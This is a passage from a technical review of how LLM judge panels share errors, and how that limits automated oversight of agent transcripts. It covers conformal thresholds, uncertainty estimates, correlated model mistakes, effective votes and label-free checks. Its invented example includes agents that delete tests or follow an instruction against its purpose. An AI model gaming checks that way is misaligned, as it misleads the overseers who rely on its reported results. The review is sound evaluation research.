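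A guarantee about the average error rate can also fail when the mix of cases changes. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested this with multiple-choice science questions. They set one threshold using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then applied it to a set in which half were hard. The error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials for one model and 32% for another. With a separate threshold for each level of difficulty, neither model exceeded the limit in any trial.

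Separate thresholds require more human labels, because each group must pass its own test. They also leave more cases unanswered. In an experiment where the mix did not change, the researchers' full method, which certifies every group at once, cut the share of questions that one model answered from 85% to 48%. Someone also has to define the groups beforehand. A company that had never noticed the gap between instruction and purpose would have no reason to give those 600 transcripts their own threshold.

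### Separating ignorance from disagreement

Low confidence can arise because the judge lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) or because people disagree about the case (aleatoric uncertainty), and the two are hard to tell apart in practice. In Jung and colleagues' experiment with chatbot conversations, an average of 90% of annotators agreed with the majority on the cases the system labelled, compared with 82% on those it left unlabelled.

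*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) estimates the two parts of a judge's uncertainty separately. If a pool of experts labelled a case, their answers would form a distribution p over the possible labels. The aleatoric part is the spread of p, and the epistemic part is uncertainty about what p is.

The judge predicts this distribution, and the method counts its prediction q as equivalent to λ human labels. Here λ is a measure of trust in the judge, which a regression estimates for each case from features such as its similarity to cases that people have already labelled. Real labels then add to the prediction. If c holds the number of human votes for each label, the belief about p is a Dirichlet distribution (a standard way to express uncertainty about a set of proportions) with parameters

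α = λq + c

The α here is unrelated to the error target above. If m is the mean of this distribution and y is the next human label, total uncertainty splits exactly in two:

H(m) = E[H(p)] + I(y; p)

The first term on the right is the expected aleatoric uncertainty. The second measures epistemic uncertainty as how much we would learn about p from one more label.

Suppose the judge predicts an even split between two labels for each of two cases, and λ is 5 for both. Nobody has labelled the first case, while ten people have labelled the second and split five to five. Total uncertainty is 1 bit for both, so they tie when ranked by entropy. The epistemic part is 0.13 bits for the first case and 0.05 bits for the second, so the next human label should go to the first.

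Lail tested the method on 500 imaginary three-sided dice, for which the true answer is known exactly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra read a description of each die, predicted how 100 rolls would come out and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The descriptions ranged from uninformative to very informative. Error is the total difference between the predicted and true proportions, and can range from 0 to 2.

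| Information in the description | Judge's error | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| Weak | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| Directional | 0.34 | 59.1 |
| Strong | 0.007 | 14.8 |

The judge reported the most confidence when it had no information, and little confidence in predictions that were almost perfect. Sending the least confident cases for more labels worked no better than choosing cases at random. Lail's estimates did much better. The epistemic estimate had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the actual error and only 0.08 with the true spread of the die. The aleatoric estimate had a correlation of −0.12 with the error and 0.45 with the spread. However, the regression had an advantage because it was given the kind of description each die had.

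The second experiment used ChaosNLI, a collection of 3,113 sentence pairs. One hundred people had labelled each pair according to whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The method began with between 0 and 10 of these labels for each pair and chose a tenth of the pairs for further labelling. The table shows how much each rule reduced the total error:

| Rule for choosing pairs | Error removed |
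|---|---|
| Highest epistemic uncertainty | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Highest total uncertainty (entropy) | 8.2 |

Epistemic ranking removed 83% more error than entropy ranking, although the 95% interval for the difference is wide, from 1.7 to 11.9 units. Its lead over choosing the pairs with the fewest labels is too small to be meaningful. The regression gave the judge about the same weight on every pair, equivalent to roughly five labels, so epistemic ranking also mostly ordered pairs by their number of labels.

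This limits what the company in the example could gain. None of its 10,000 transcripts has a human label yet, so counting labels can't rank them. Lail shows that when the evidence is equal everywhere, epistemic ranking and entropy give nearly the same order. Any benefit in a first round of review would have to come from identifying transcripts that are unfamiliar to the judge, and the method has been shown to do this only with dice.

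### How many errors come with high confidence

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, studied a judge whose confidence is unusually informative. JEV is a commercial service that returns a probability for each label and writes no text. A thousand judgements cost about 4 cents, compared with 12 dollars for GPT-6 Astra. The researchers compared JEV with other judges on RewardBench, a set of mostly ordinary preference questions, and on JudgeBench, which has harder questions with objectively correct answers. They counted how many of each judge's errors had a confidence of at least 0.9:

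| Judge | Confident errors, RewardBench | Confident errors, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| JEV | 21% | 12% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 68% |

If people reviewed every JudgeBench case where the judge's confidence was below 0.9, they would see 88% of JEV's errors and 32% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. For JEV, they would have to check 212 of the 350 cases, so the rule saves much less work on hard cases than on easy ones.

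The study also shows that GPT-6, a much stronger judge, was wrong on 15 of the 75 JudgeBench cases that JEV got wrong. GPT-6 made only 24 errors in total, so checking the cases where the two judges disagree would find the other nine, a coverage of 0.38.

JEV reported a confidence of 1 on 2,332 cases across RewardBench, JudgeBench and HaluEval, which tests whether answers match the supplied evidence. JEV and GPT-6 were both right or both wrong on all but two of these cases. Both scored 97.8%, so they shared about 50 apparent errors that neither JEV's confidence nor a comparison with GPT-6 could reveal. Some of these are probably mistakes in the benchmarks. When a reviewer re-examined 26 HaluEval cases that both judges seemed to have missed, the evidence did not support the benchmark's label in 24. Rao and Callison-Burch also found that cheaper language models repeat most of JEV's confident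 errors.

Shared errors also occur at low confidence, where human review can find them. JEV was wrong on 96 of the 214 cases where its confidence was below 0.6, and GPT-6 was also wrong on 33 of those 96. Passing these cases to GPT-6 would have left those 33 errors uncorrected.

Li and colleagues showed that a stronger judge can handle most of the cases JEV is unsure about. Using a confidence threshold of 0.9, fixed in advance, JEV passed 31% of 1,610 new pairs to GPT-6, including 85% of the pairs JEV had got wrong. The combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. The right threshold varied greatly between benchmarks. JEV could decide every RewardBench case itself while keeping accuracy within half a percentage point of GPT-6's, but on JudgeBench it could decide only about a tenth of the cases.

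Confidence was less useful for finding errors when something misled the judge. When the worse of two answers was written more elaborately, JEV was wrong on 7.9% of the cases in which its confidence was at least 0.9, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was more elaborate. Confidence failed as a guide on 200 general answers that came without reference text. JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 matched the human labels only 54% to 56% of the time, although their average confidences were between 0.91 and 0.96, and JEV's confidence ranked errors no better than chance.

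### Low-confidence transcripts in the example

In the invented example, the judges agree with low confidence on 1,000 transcripts, and 50 of these labels are wrong. If the company uses all 500 of its reviews on this group, it can expect to find about 25 errors, all of them shared. A random 500 from the full set would contain only eight or nine shared errors.

However, the company would correct fewer labels overall than the 150 it could expect from the split cases, or even the 31 from a random sample. The error rate in the low-confidence group (5%) is slightly below the average for all transcripts (6.2%).

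Reviewing low-confidence cases would uncover 25 errors, but none of the 120 in the scenario where the instruction and its purpose diverge. Doubling the budget would uncover the other 25 low-confidence errors and still none of the 120. Running the same prompt again on a transcript with deleted tests would probably produce the same literal reading of the instruction. Simulated Annotators might lower the judges' confidence if one of the worked examples showed a person rejecting that kind of shortcut, but someone would first have to find and label such a transcript.

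## How often judges make the same mistake

The invented example assumes 170 shared errors in 10,000 transcripts. If real judges rarely made the same mistake, reviewing the split cases would find almost every wrong label, and the 8,500 agreed cases would need little attention. Engineers had similar hopes for software decades ago, and a well-known experiment tested whether they were right.

### A precedent from software

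In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the system acts on the majority output. Some engineers also proposed assuming that a test output was correct whenever two versions produced it, to avoid having to check it. Both ideas depend on separately written programs failing on different inputs.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a test of 27 programs that students at two universities wrote from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

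The programs were individually very reliable, and 23 of them were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities often failed together.

Knight and Leveson could read the programs to find out what had gone wrong. One condition required the program to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, and more than one programmer checked for an angle of zero but forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. The researchers did not blame the specification, which an earlier project had tested for ambiguities. They suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, or that testing removes unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

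Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the work, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Later work by Hatton, cited in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), showed that extra versions can still improve reliability when failures are not independent.

### Wrong answers in common

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern in the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face and 71 on another called Helm. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

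| Leaderboard | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

One wrong option is often more plausible than the others, so even models with nothing else in common would choose the same wrong answer more often than if they picked at random. Still, some pairs match strikingly often. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, and the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

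When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option more often if they were more accurate. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average did this about 13 percentage points more often than two average models. Having the same developer added only 2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, higher accuracy added 5 points and a shared developer added 7.

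Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. Their measure corrects for the agreement that accurate models reach by chance. They then had nine judges mark written answers from 39 models as right or wrong. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for the models' accuracy. One of Alibaba's larger Qwen models marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

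If an agent misreads an instruction, the judges most likely to approve the result are those that would have misread the instruction the same way.

### Effective votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much overlapping errors weaken a whole panel. Nine models from seven developers labelled 1,000 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, the collection that Lail used. For each pair, the majority of 100 human labels counted as the right answer. The models' error rates ranged from 28% to 36%.

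| Verdicts of the nine judges | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|
| All right | 290 |
| All wrong, with the same label | 29 |
| All wrong, with different labels | 22 |
| Some right and some wrong | 659 |

All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, so β was 5.1%. Independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one pair in 1,000. The judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and right on 290 (90.9%) of them. A person who reviewed every disagreement would have seen the 22 pairs on which the judges gave different wrong labels, but none of the 29 on which they all gave the same wrong label.

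Kohli summarises the overlap as a number of effective votes. Suppose that each of k judges has errors with variance v, and that every pair of judges has error correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is

(v/k) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For n independent judges it would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges whose average would be equally steady:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

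Nine judges count as nine if ρ, their average correlation, is 0, and as one if it is 1. Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, so n_eff is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. With the same correlation, three judges would count as 1.68 and five as 1.95, and a panel of any size would count as less than 1/ρ, or 2.56.

The extra judges added almost nothing to accuracy. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs and the best single judge on 71.8%, while a simulation of independent judges with similar individual errors reached about 94%. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed little of that gap. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and making the judges' output more random left the effective number of independent judges (n_eff) between 2.15 and 2.18. When the judges reasoned in writing first, it fell to 1.94.

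A panel's effective number of votes measures how well averaging cancels the judges' errors, but not how often every judge is wrong. Kohli's nine judges were worth about two votes by this measure, and all nine were wrong on 51 pairs in 1,000. Two independent judges with the panel's average error rate of 32% would both be wrong on about 105.

### The all-wrong rate

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, argues that β, the share of cases every judge gets wrong, is the number to measure. A system that outputs one of the judges' labels can't be right on those cases, so its accuracy is at most 1 − β. This limit applies to majority votes, to routers (which pick one model to trust on each case) and to cascades (which pass unsure cases from one model to the next). In the invented example, β is 1.7%, so even a perfect router could not exceed 98.3%. The majority vote reaches 93.8%.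 Human reviewers can exceed the limit because they can give a label that no judge gave.

Many developers report the average pairwise correlation instead, but Chen proves that with three or more judges it can't determine β. The proof compares two panels of three judges. Each row of this table covers a quarter of the cases:

| Judges wrong in panel A | Judges wrong in panel B |
|---|---|
| None | 1 only |
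| 1 and 2 | 2 only |
| 1 and 3 | 3 only |
| 2 and 3 | 1, 2 and 3 |

In both panels, each judge is wrong half the time and any two judges are both wrong a quarter of the time, as expected by chance, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But β is 0 for panel A and 25% for panel B. If there are only two possible labels, both panels are unanimous on a quarter of the cases, and panel A is right in all of those cases while panel B is wrong in all of them.

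Judges that are wrong half the time are no use to anyone, but the same thing can happen with good ones. In the invented example, the judges are wrong on 8.2% of transcripts on average. If their errors are spread evenly among them, the correlation between any two is 0.34. Here are three panels that all have those figures:

| Transcripts out of 10,000 | Fewest shared errors | The example | Most shared errors |
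|---|---|---|---|
| One judge wrong | 540 | 1,050 | 1,500 |
| Two judges wrong | 960 | 450 | 0 |
| All three wrong | 0 | 170 | 320 |
| Majority label wrong | 960 | 620 | 320 |

All three panels split on 1,500 transcripts, so the company could not tell them apart by counting disagreements. The panel in the last column has the most accurate majority vote, but reviewing its split cases would never correct a label. The first column's panel has a majority vote that is wrong three times as often, but all of its errors are in the split cases. A company that chose the panel with the most accurate majority vote could therefore have fewer errors, but ones that are much harder to find.

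Chen also measured β directly. On 330 competition mathematics problems, 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. The 95% interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%, because there were so few of these shared failures. A standard statistical model that used only the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. The 17 include problems on which the models gave different wrong answers, so unanimous agreement would hide at most that many errors.

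The format of the questions strongly affected how often every model failed on the same one. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions, first with answer options and then without. All 18 models got the same 10 questions wrong without options, but there was no question they all got wrong with options. A model that doesn't know the answer can still guess the right option, and among many models at least one probably will. A panel of five language models graded the written answers. The number of questions that every model got wrong fell to 3 if one grader's approval was enough to count an answer as correct, and rose to 19 if all five had to approve.

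### Judges from different developers

Drawing a panel's judges from different developers might reduce shared mistakes, because their models should have different weaknesses. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) provides a test of this idea. It used seven models from seven developers, each with three different prompts, as 21 judges. They decided whether a product description supported a stated attribute, such as a silver finish on a laptop stand.

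The average error correlation was 0.53 between two prompts for the same model and about a third lower, at 0.34, between models from different developers. Across all pairs it was 0.36, which made the 21 judges worth about 2.6 independent votes. If two judges are each wrong on 10% of cases, the coverage formula of Gorbett and colleagues implies that the second catches 42% of the first one's errors at a correlation of 0.53 and 59% at 0.34.

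Three judges from different developers were also more accurate on average (91.8%) than one model with three prompts (89.9%). The full panel reached about 95%, three percentage points above its best member, whereas Kohli's panel barely matched its best member.

The benefit is smaller compared with using a second model from the same developer. In Kohli's panel, the two pairs of models that shared a developer had correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for the other pairs. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each developer, the seven judges were worth 1.93 votes, less than the 2.09 of an average panel of seven. The best judges tended to be wrong on the same difficult cases. Chen also found that correlations were only slightly higher between models from the same developer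 than between models from different developers, by 0.07 on one set of questions and 0.02 on another.

Scarinci and colleagues may also have underestimated the overlap, because their method has the same flaw as discrepant analysis. Each product had an original label from the program that generated the data, and an expert checked that label only if the judges' majority contradicted it. In the other 89% of cases, the researchers treated the original label as correct. If every judge made the same mistake as the program, they counted every judge as right.

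They partly addressed it with an audit of 400 of the accepted cases. An expert overturned 12 of the 300 cases on which some judges had dissented and none of the 100 on which all 21 had agreed. A second expert, who could not see the panel's verdict, also overturned none of the 100. This is the best evidence here that unanimity can be trustworthy, although an error rate as high as 3% could still produce no errors in a sample of 100. The task also has fairly objective answers, since the description usually either supports the attribute or doesn't.

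Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether a judge of a different design, such as JEV, is more promising than one from a different developer. They used seven collections of graded essays, dialogues and answers. From each collection they took JEV's 12 most confident errors, 84 in all, and looked at three language models' verdicts on the same cases.

The language models gave the same wrong answer as JEV in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%). If errors were independent, the expected figure would be 50.3%. The researchers calculated the expected figure from how often each model gave that same wrong grade on other cases with the same criterion and human label, so the comparison already accounts for a general tendency to grade too low.

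Other models repeated the most confident errors of Perplexity's Decider, a similar judge from another company, in 86.5% of verdicts, compared with an expected 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three vendors still repeated 94.8% of JEV's confident errors and 79.8% of the Decider's.

### Why the errors overlap

The cause of a shared error affects what a developer can do about it. If the judges lack a rule that people take for granted, the developer can add it to the rubric. If training gave the judges the same tendency, a clearer rubric may not help. If the human label is wrong, the judges may not have made an error.

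Doubtful labels explain part of the overlap. In 43% of Kohli's all-wrong pairs, fewer than half of the 100 people had chosen the label that counted as right. Rao and Callison-Burch could compare several people's grades for 72 of JEV's confident errors, and the people disagreed on 62 of them. A second group of people might have decided many of these cases differently. But mathematics problems have definite answers, and Chen found more all-wrong cases there than the pairwise correlations predicted.

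Judges may also make the same mistakes because some cases are hard for all of them. To test this, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among sentence pairs on which people had disagreed to a similar degree. If that kind of difficulty explained the overlap, the correlation would have survived the shuffling, but it fell from 0.39 to 0.06. Even on 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes. The shuffling test can't rule out shared errors on pairs that are hard for models but not for people.

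Kohli's data also suggest that the judges share a bias towards the label "contradiction". They chose it for about half of the sentence pairs that all of them got wrong, although only 16.5% of all pairs were contradictions. The prompt named the three labels without defining them, so the models may have understood "contradiction" more broadly than the human labellers did.

Unstated conventions could produce the same effect in grading. In the essays by language learners, human graders put 36% of their marks in the top two levels, while JEV and the three language models put at most 4% there. The graders may have followed a convention that the rubric left out, or the models may be biased against high marks.

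Another possible explanation for the errors is that JEV, as its developer warns, may take negation and the scope of a statement too literally. But the language models had instructions to pay attention to both and still repeated nearly all of JEV's confident errors.

None of these studies varied the training data, so they can't isolate its effect, and most developers don't disclose theirs. The Decider's released training code uses a model closely related to one of the three language-model judges to label some of the training examples, which is one way for habits to spread between models.

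Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that their data cannot show whether the judges' shared mistakes come from literal reading, missing conventions, common training or disagreement among graders. They suggest giving the same rubric to people with no training in grading. If those people make the same mistakes as the judges, the rubric is probably missing something. If they don't, the models probably share a tendency that people lack.

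### From language and mathematics to intent

None of these studies tested judgements of whether an agent did what its user wanted, but their correlations are similar across quite different tasks. Kohli found average correlations between 0.33 and 0.44 on three kinds of sentence judgement and on RewardBench's preference questions, and Scarinci and colleagues found 0.36. It seems reasonable to expect similar correlations for judgements of intent, although Kohli cautions that tasks such as code review may differ.

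Ambiguity is also a reason to expect more overlap in mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* notes that programmers with the same training or reference materials tend to misinterpret an ambiguous specification in the same way. A user's request to an agent is often far more ambiguous than the specification Knight and Leveson carefully prepared.

The share of unanimous verdicts that are wrong is much harder to generalise to other panels and data. Kohli drew a third of the sentence pairs from those on which people disagreed most, and the individual judges were wrong about a third of the time. Unanimous verdicts from a panel good enough to use in practice should be wrong less often than these were.

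The number of labels also affects how often judges make the same mistake. With only two labels, judges who were all wrong about a case would have to have chosen the same wrong label. Lucky guesses would prevent some of these shared errors, because a judge who guessed correctly would disagree with those who were wrong.

If Kohli's error rate of 9.1% applied to the 8,500 agreed transcripts in the invented example, about 770 labels would be wrong, rather than the 170 that the example assumes. The audit of product labels is consistent with anywhere from zero to about 250 wrong labels among the same transcripts.

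## What can be learned about shared errors without human labels

In the invented example, 170 of the 8,500 labels the judges agreed on are wrong. The company would save a lot of work if it could estimate that number, or find the wrong labels, from the judges' existing output alone. It can do this only if that output contains some information about the errors that all the judges make.

### Shared error and own error

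Suppose that judge j gives a case the score rⱼ and that the case's true quality is q. Afrin and Shihab consider a model in which the judge's error has two parts, c, which every judge on the panel shares, and uⱼ, which belongs to that judge alone:

rⱼ = q + c + uⱼ

Both parts vary from case to case. A liking for long answers that all the judges have would be part of c, and one judge's misreading of a particular answer would be part of uⱼ. If the parts average zero and are unrelated to one another, the average of J judges' scores has an error with variance

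Var(c) + Var(u)/J

The expected disagreement, measured as the variance D of the judges' scores for a case, is

E[D] = ((J − 1)/J) × Var(u)

Adding judges reduces the second term of the first formula and leaves Var(c) as it was, which is why Kohli's nine judges were worth only about two votes. The formula for disagreement does not contain c at all. Here are two invented panels of four judges:

| | Panel A | Panel B |
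|---|---|---|
| Variance of the shared error, Var(c) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Variance of each judge's own error, Var(u) | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Expected disagreement | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Variance of the average score's error | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Panel B's judges disagree a third as much as panel A's, but their average score is considerably worse. A developer who chose the panel with the more consistent judges would choose B.

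The same holds for yes-or-no labels, where a shared error flips every judge's answer at once. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, Gun (2026) had four open-weight models read the same selected passages from 15,600 annual reports by US companies and flag reports that stated a numerical limit in a loan agreement, such as a maximum level of debt. Gun then changed the rule for all four models on whether to count limits found only in loan contracts attached to the report. Counting them raised the share of reports that each model flagged by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, from about 20%. It also cut the measured growth in such disclosures since the early 2000s from about 13 points to under 8. Disagreement between any two models moved by at most 0.3 points, so a researcher looking only at the agreement rate would have thought the choice of rule hardly mattered.

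### Why the scores fit more than one explanation

Afrin and Shihab's proof that scores alone cannot reveal a shared error is short. Take any amount h, which can differ from case to case but averages zero. Add it to the true quality and subtract it from the shared error:

(q + h) + (c − h) + uⱼ = q + c + uⱼ

If three judges each rate a behaviour's severity at 1, they may all be right, or the behaviour may deserve a 4 and the judges may share an error of −3. The scores are the same either way, and adding more judges or cases doesn't change that. Afrin and Shihab conclude that distinguishing these possibilities requires either an outside measure of quality or an assumption about how the errors behave.

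Human labels are the obvious outside measure, but mistakes in them look just like shared errors. If a reviewer's label is q + η, where η is the reviewer's own error, then judge j appears to be wrong by c + uⱼ − η. Because the same η enters every judge's apparent error, the variance of the shared error appears to be Var(c) + Var(η), while disagreement among the judges stays the same. In the invented example, 2% of the agreed labels are wrong. If reviewers were also wrong on 2% of these transcripts, independently of the judges, they would overturn about 3.9% of the labels, making the shared error rate look almost twice as high as it is.

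Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures can remove this distortion if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors. The developer calculates the judges' apparent errors against each measure, then takes the covariance between the two sets, which cancels the measures' own errors. This worked almost perfectly on simulated data, but the conditions are much harder to meet in practice. When they used two AI judges from different model families as the outside measures, the rank correlation between the two was 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so they could hardly both have measured quality well on the open-ended prompts.

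For yes-or-no labels, *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes a correction that needs only one human label per case. The developer must know how often the human reviewers err, and the reviewers' errors must be unrelated to the judge's among cases with the same true answer. The second condition is doubtful for transcripts that mislead both people and models.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

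Statisticians have long tried to measure accuracy without an answer key. The best-known method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, starts with a guess at each case's label, usually the majority vote. It estimates each judge's error rates as if the guesses were right, uses those rates to weight the votes and revise the guesses, and repeats until the estimates barely change.

The method assumes conditional independence, meaning that once the true label is fixed, one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. Reasonably accurate judges would then rarely make the same mistake, so frequent agreement would be good evidence of accuracy. When errors are dependent, the method counts shared mistakes as correct answers.

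The invented example shows how large the damage can be. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that all three judges have the same error rate p for both labels. If their errors were independent, they would all agree with probability

(1 − p)³ + p³ = 1 − 3p(1 − p)

They agree on 85% of the transcripts, which gives p = 5.3%, but their true average error rate is 8.2%. An error rate of 5.3% also implies that all three would be wrong together on p³ of the transcripts, or between one and two in 10,000. The actual number is 170. The model reproduces the observed numbers of agreements and splits exactly, so checking its fit would not show that these estimates are wrong. It would give the same estimate for the two alternative panels in the previous section, which had 0 and 320 shared errors.

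Gorbett and colleagues tested the method on real models. Two judges cannot share more errors than the better one makes, so the measured rate of shared errors should not exceed the better judge's estimated error rate. For the models' direct answers, it did so in 132 of 379 comparisons, including 51 of the 78 for film reviews. The method also does little to improve a panel's labels. Kohli found that it and a simpler scheme, which weights judges by accuracy, closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one, even when the correct answers were available for setting the weights.

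Adding more judges does not solve the problem. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example in which every judge is better than chance, yet the panel sometimes favours the wrong label as a group. A method that assumes the judges are independent treats this as overwhelming evidence for the wrong label, and its error rate does not approach zero however many judges are added. A method that used the true dependence between judges could make the error rate as small as desired with enough judges.

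Repeated checks of a single label go wrong in the same way. Suppose a check is three times as likely to approve a right label as a wrong one. If the checks are independent, five approvals multiply the odds that the label is right by 243. If a shared bias makes every check approve the label regardless of whether it is right, the five approvals provide no evidence. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a system which ignores such a bias can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. The paper's system allows for both explanations of the approvals, a right label or a shared bias, and can request a fresh label or a final ruling instead of another check.

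Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to estimate the dependence from the scores by looking for hidden factors that move several judges' scores together. They assume that the strongest factor is quality. On 12 benchmarks, this reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining scores. But if answer length influenced the judges' scores more strongly than quality did, the method would measure length instead. When the assumption is in doubt, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated cases to identify the quality factor. In Afrin and Shihab's test on mathematics problems, the method did no better than a plain average of five judges, although the intervals were wide.

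*Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) showed how to detect strongly dependent classifiers without labels, given a particular model of the dependence. Medical researchers who lack a perfect diagnosis must also choose a model. *Latent Class Log-Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) simulated several tests for the same disease. Specifying in the model which tests depended on one another improved the estimates substantially. When the model had to infer this from the data, it did reasonably well if the dependence occurred only among patients with the disease, but it often failed to reach a stable answer for more complex patterns.

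### What a contradiction proves

When judges split over a case with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, so some errors are certain even without labels. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* that if the judges agree on everything, no level of accuracy can be ruled out. In the invented example, the judges split on 1,500 transcripts, so at least 1,500 of the panel's 30,000 verdicts (5%) are wrong. The 8,500 transcripts on which they agreed add nothing to this minimum.

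A developer can learn more by asking a judge related questions and looking for answers that cannot all be true. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used this approach for tasks whose answers people could not easily check. They found a chess engine that gave opposite evaluations to equivalent positions, and an AI judge that granted a defendant bail only after they added a felony to the defendant's record.

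Gorbett and colleagues extended the idea to errors that two models share. They pair each claim with a complement, so that exactly one of the two is true. For example, "61 is smaller than 72" is paired with "61 is larger than 72". A judge that accepts both claims must have accepted a false one, even if nobody knows which it is. If two judges each accept both claims, they must have accepted the same false claim. The share of pairs on which this happens is the consistency floor, a minimum for the rate of shared errors.

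In the worked example, two judges consider 100 pairs of claims, each with one true claim and one false claim. Both judges accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in 6 of those they both also accept the true claim. The shared error rate is 10% and the consistency floor is 6%.

The other 4 errors go undetected because at least one judge accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which the researchers call a flip. A judge that accepts that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two, and rejects that it is smaller, is wrong but consistent. If both judges flip the pair, their four answers form the same pattern as those of two correct judges. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" on the two claims turns a shared error into a correct agreement without changing any answer, much as moving h does in Afrin and Shihab's proof. If only one judge flips and the other accepts both claims, the contradiction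 proves that the second judge made an error but does not show whether the first did.

Gorbett and colleagues also prove that no better minimum exists without further assumptions. The best maximum is the share of pairs on which the judges accept the same claim, since all of those claims could be false. In practice, this maximum was too high to be of much use. For the models' direct answers, its median ranged from 71% to 94% across datasets, while the median rate of shared errors ranged from 2% to 33%.

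### How many shared errors the check found

The experiments used the same 15 models and five datasets as the coverage figures given earlier. The models came from five families and ranged from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The datasets covered simple facts, questions that invite popular misconceptions, yes-or-no questions about a passage, whether one sentence follows from another, and the sentiment of film reviews. The researchers left the misconceptions dataset out of the consistency check because they could not form complements for it without using the labels.

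The models' direct answers leaned towards yes, which produces many contradictions and makes the check look better than it is. To remove this bias, the researchers raised the threshold for a yes until each model accepted as many claims as its probe, the classifier trained on its internal activity. This table shows how many of the shared errors the check could prove:

| Source of the verdict | Simple facts | Questions about a passage | Sentence pairs | Film reviews |
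|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 98% | 74% | 71% | 85% |
| Direct answers, yes-bias removed | 78% | 33% | 30% | 45% |
| Probes | 77% | 5% | 21% | 34% |

The probes had learned from both claims in each training pair, which pushed them towards consistent answers. On the questions about a passage, both probes labelled the true claim false and the false claim true in 73% of their shared errors. The check therefore works worst for judges that seldom contradict themselves, which are the kind developers would prefer to use.

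With the yes-bias removed, a large share of the claims that two models both accepted were false. On the three harder datasets, the median false share across pairs of models ranged from 8% to 37%, and the check could prove without labels that at least 2% to 11% were false. For probes, 5% to 22% of the jointly accepted claims were false, and the check could prove this for only 0.5% to 5%. On simple facts, the false share was below 3% for both models and probes.

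Probes shared fewer errors because they were more accurate. Two models answering directly both accepted 13.3% of false claims, averaged over the five datasets, while two probes both accepted 9.1%. Almost all of the difference came from the overlap expected by chance, which falls as judges become more accurate. The correlation between errors was about the same, at 0.25 for direct answers and 0.28 for probes.

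### Pairing models from different families

The results also bear on the advice to choose judges from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues used two kinds of probe. One classifies a claim by whether the model's activity is closer to its average for true claims or for false ones, and the other is a logistic regression. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation for both kinds, but hardly changed the share of false claims that both models accepted:

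| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, average-based probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
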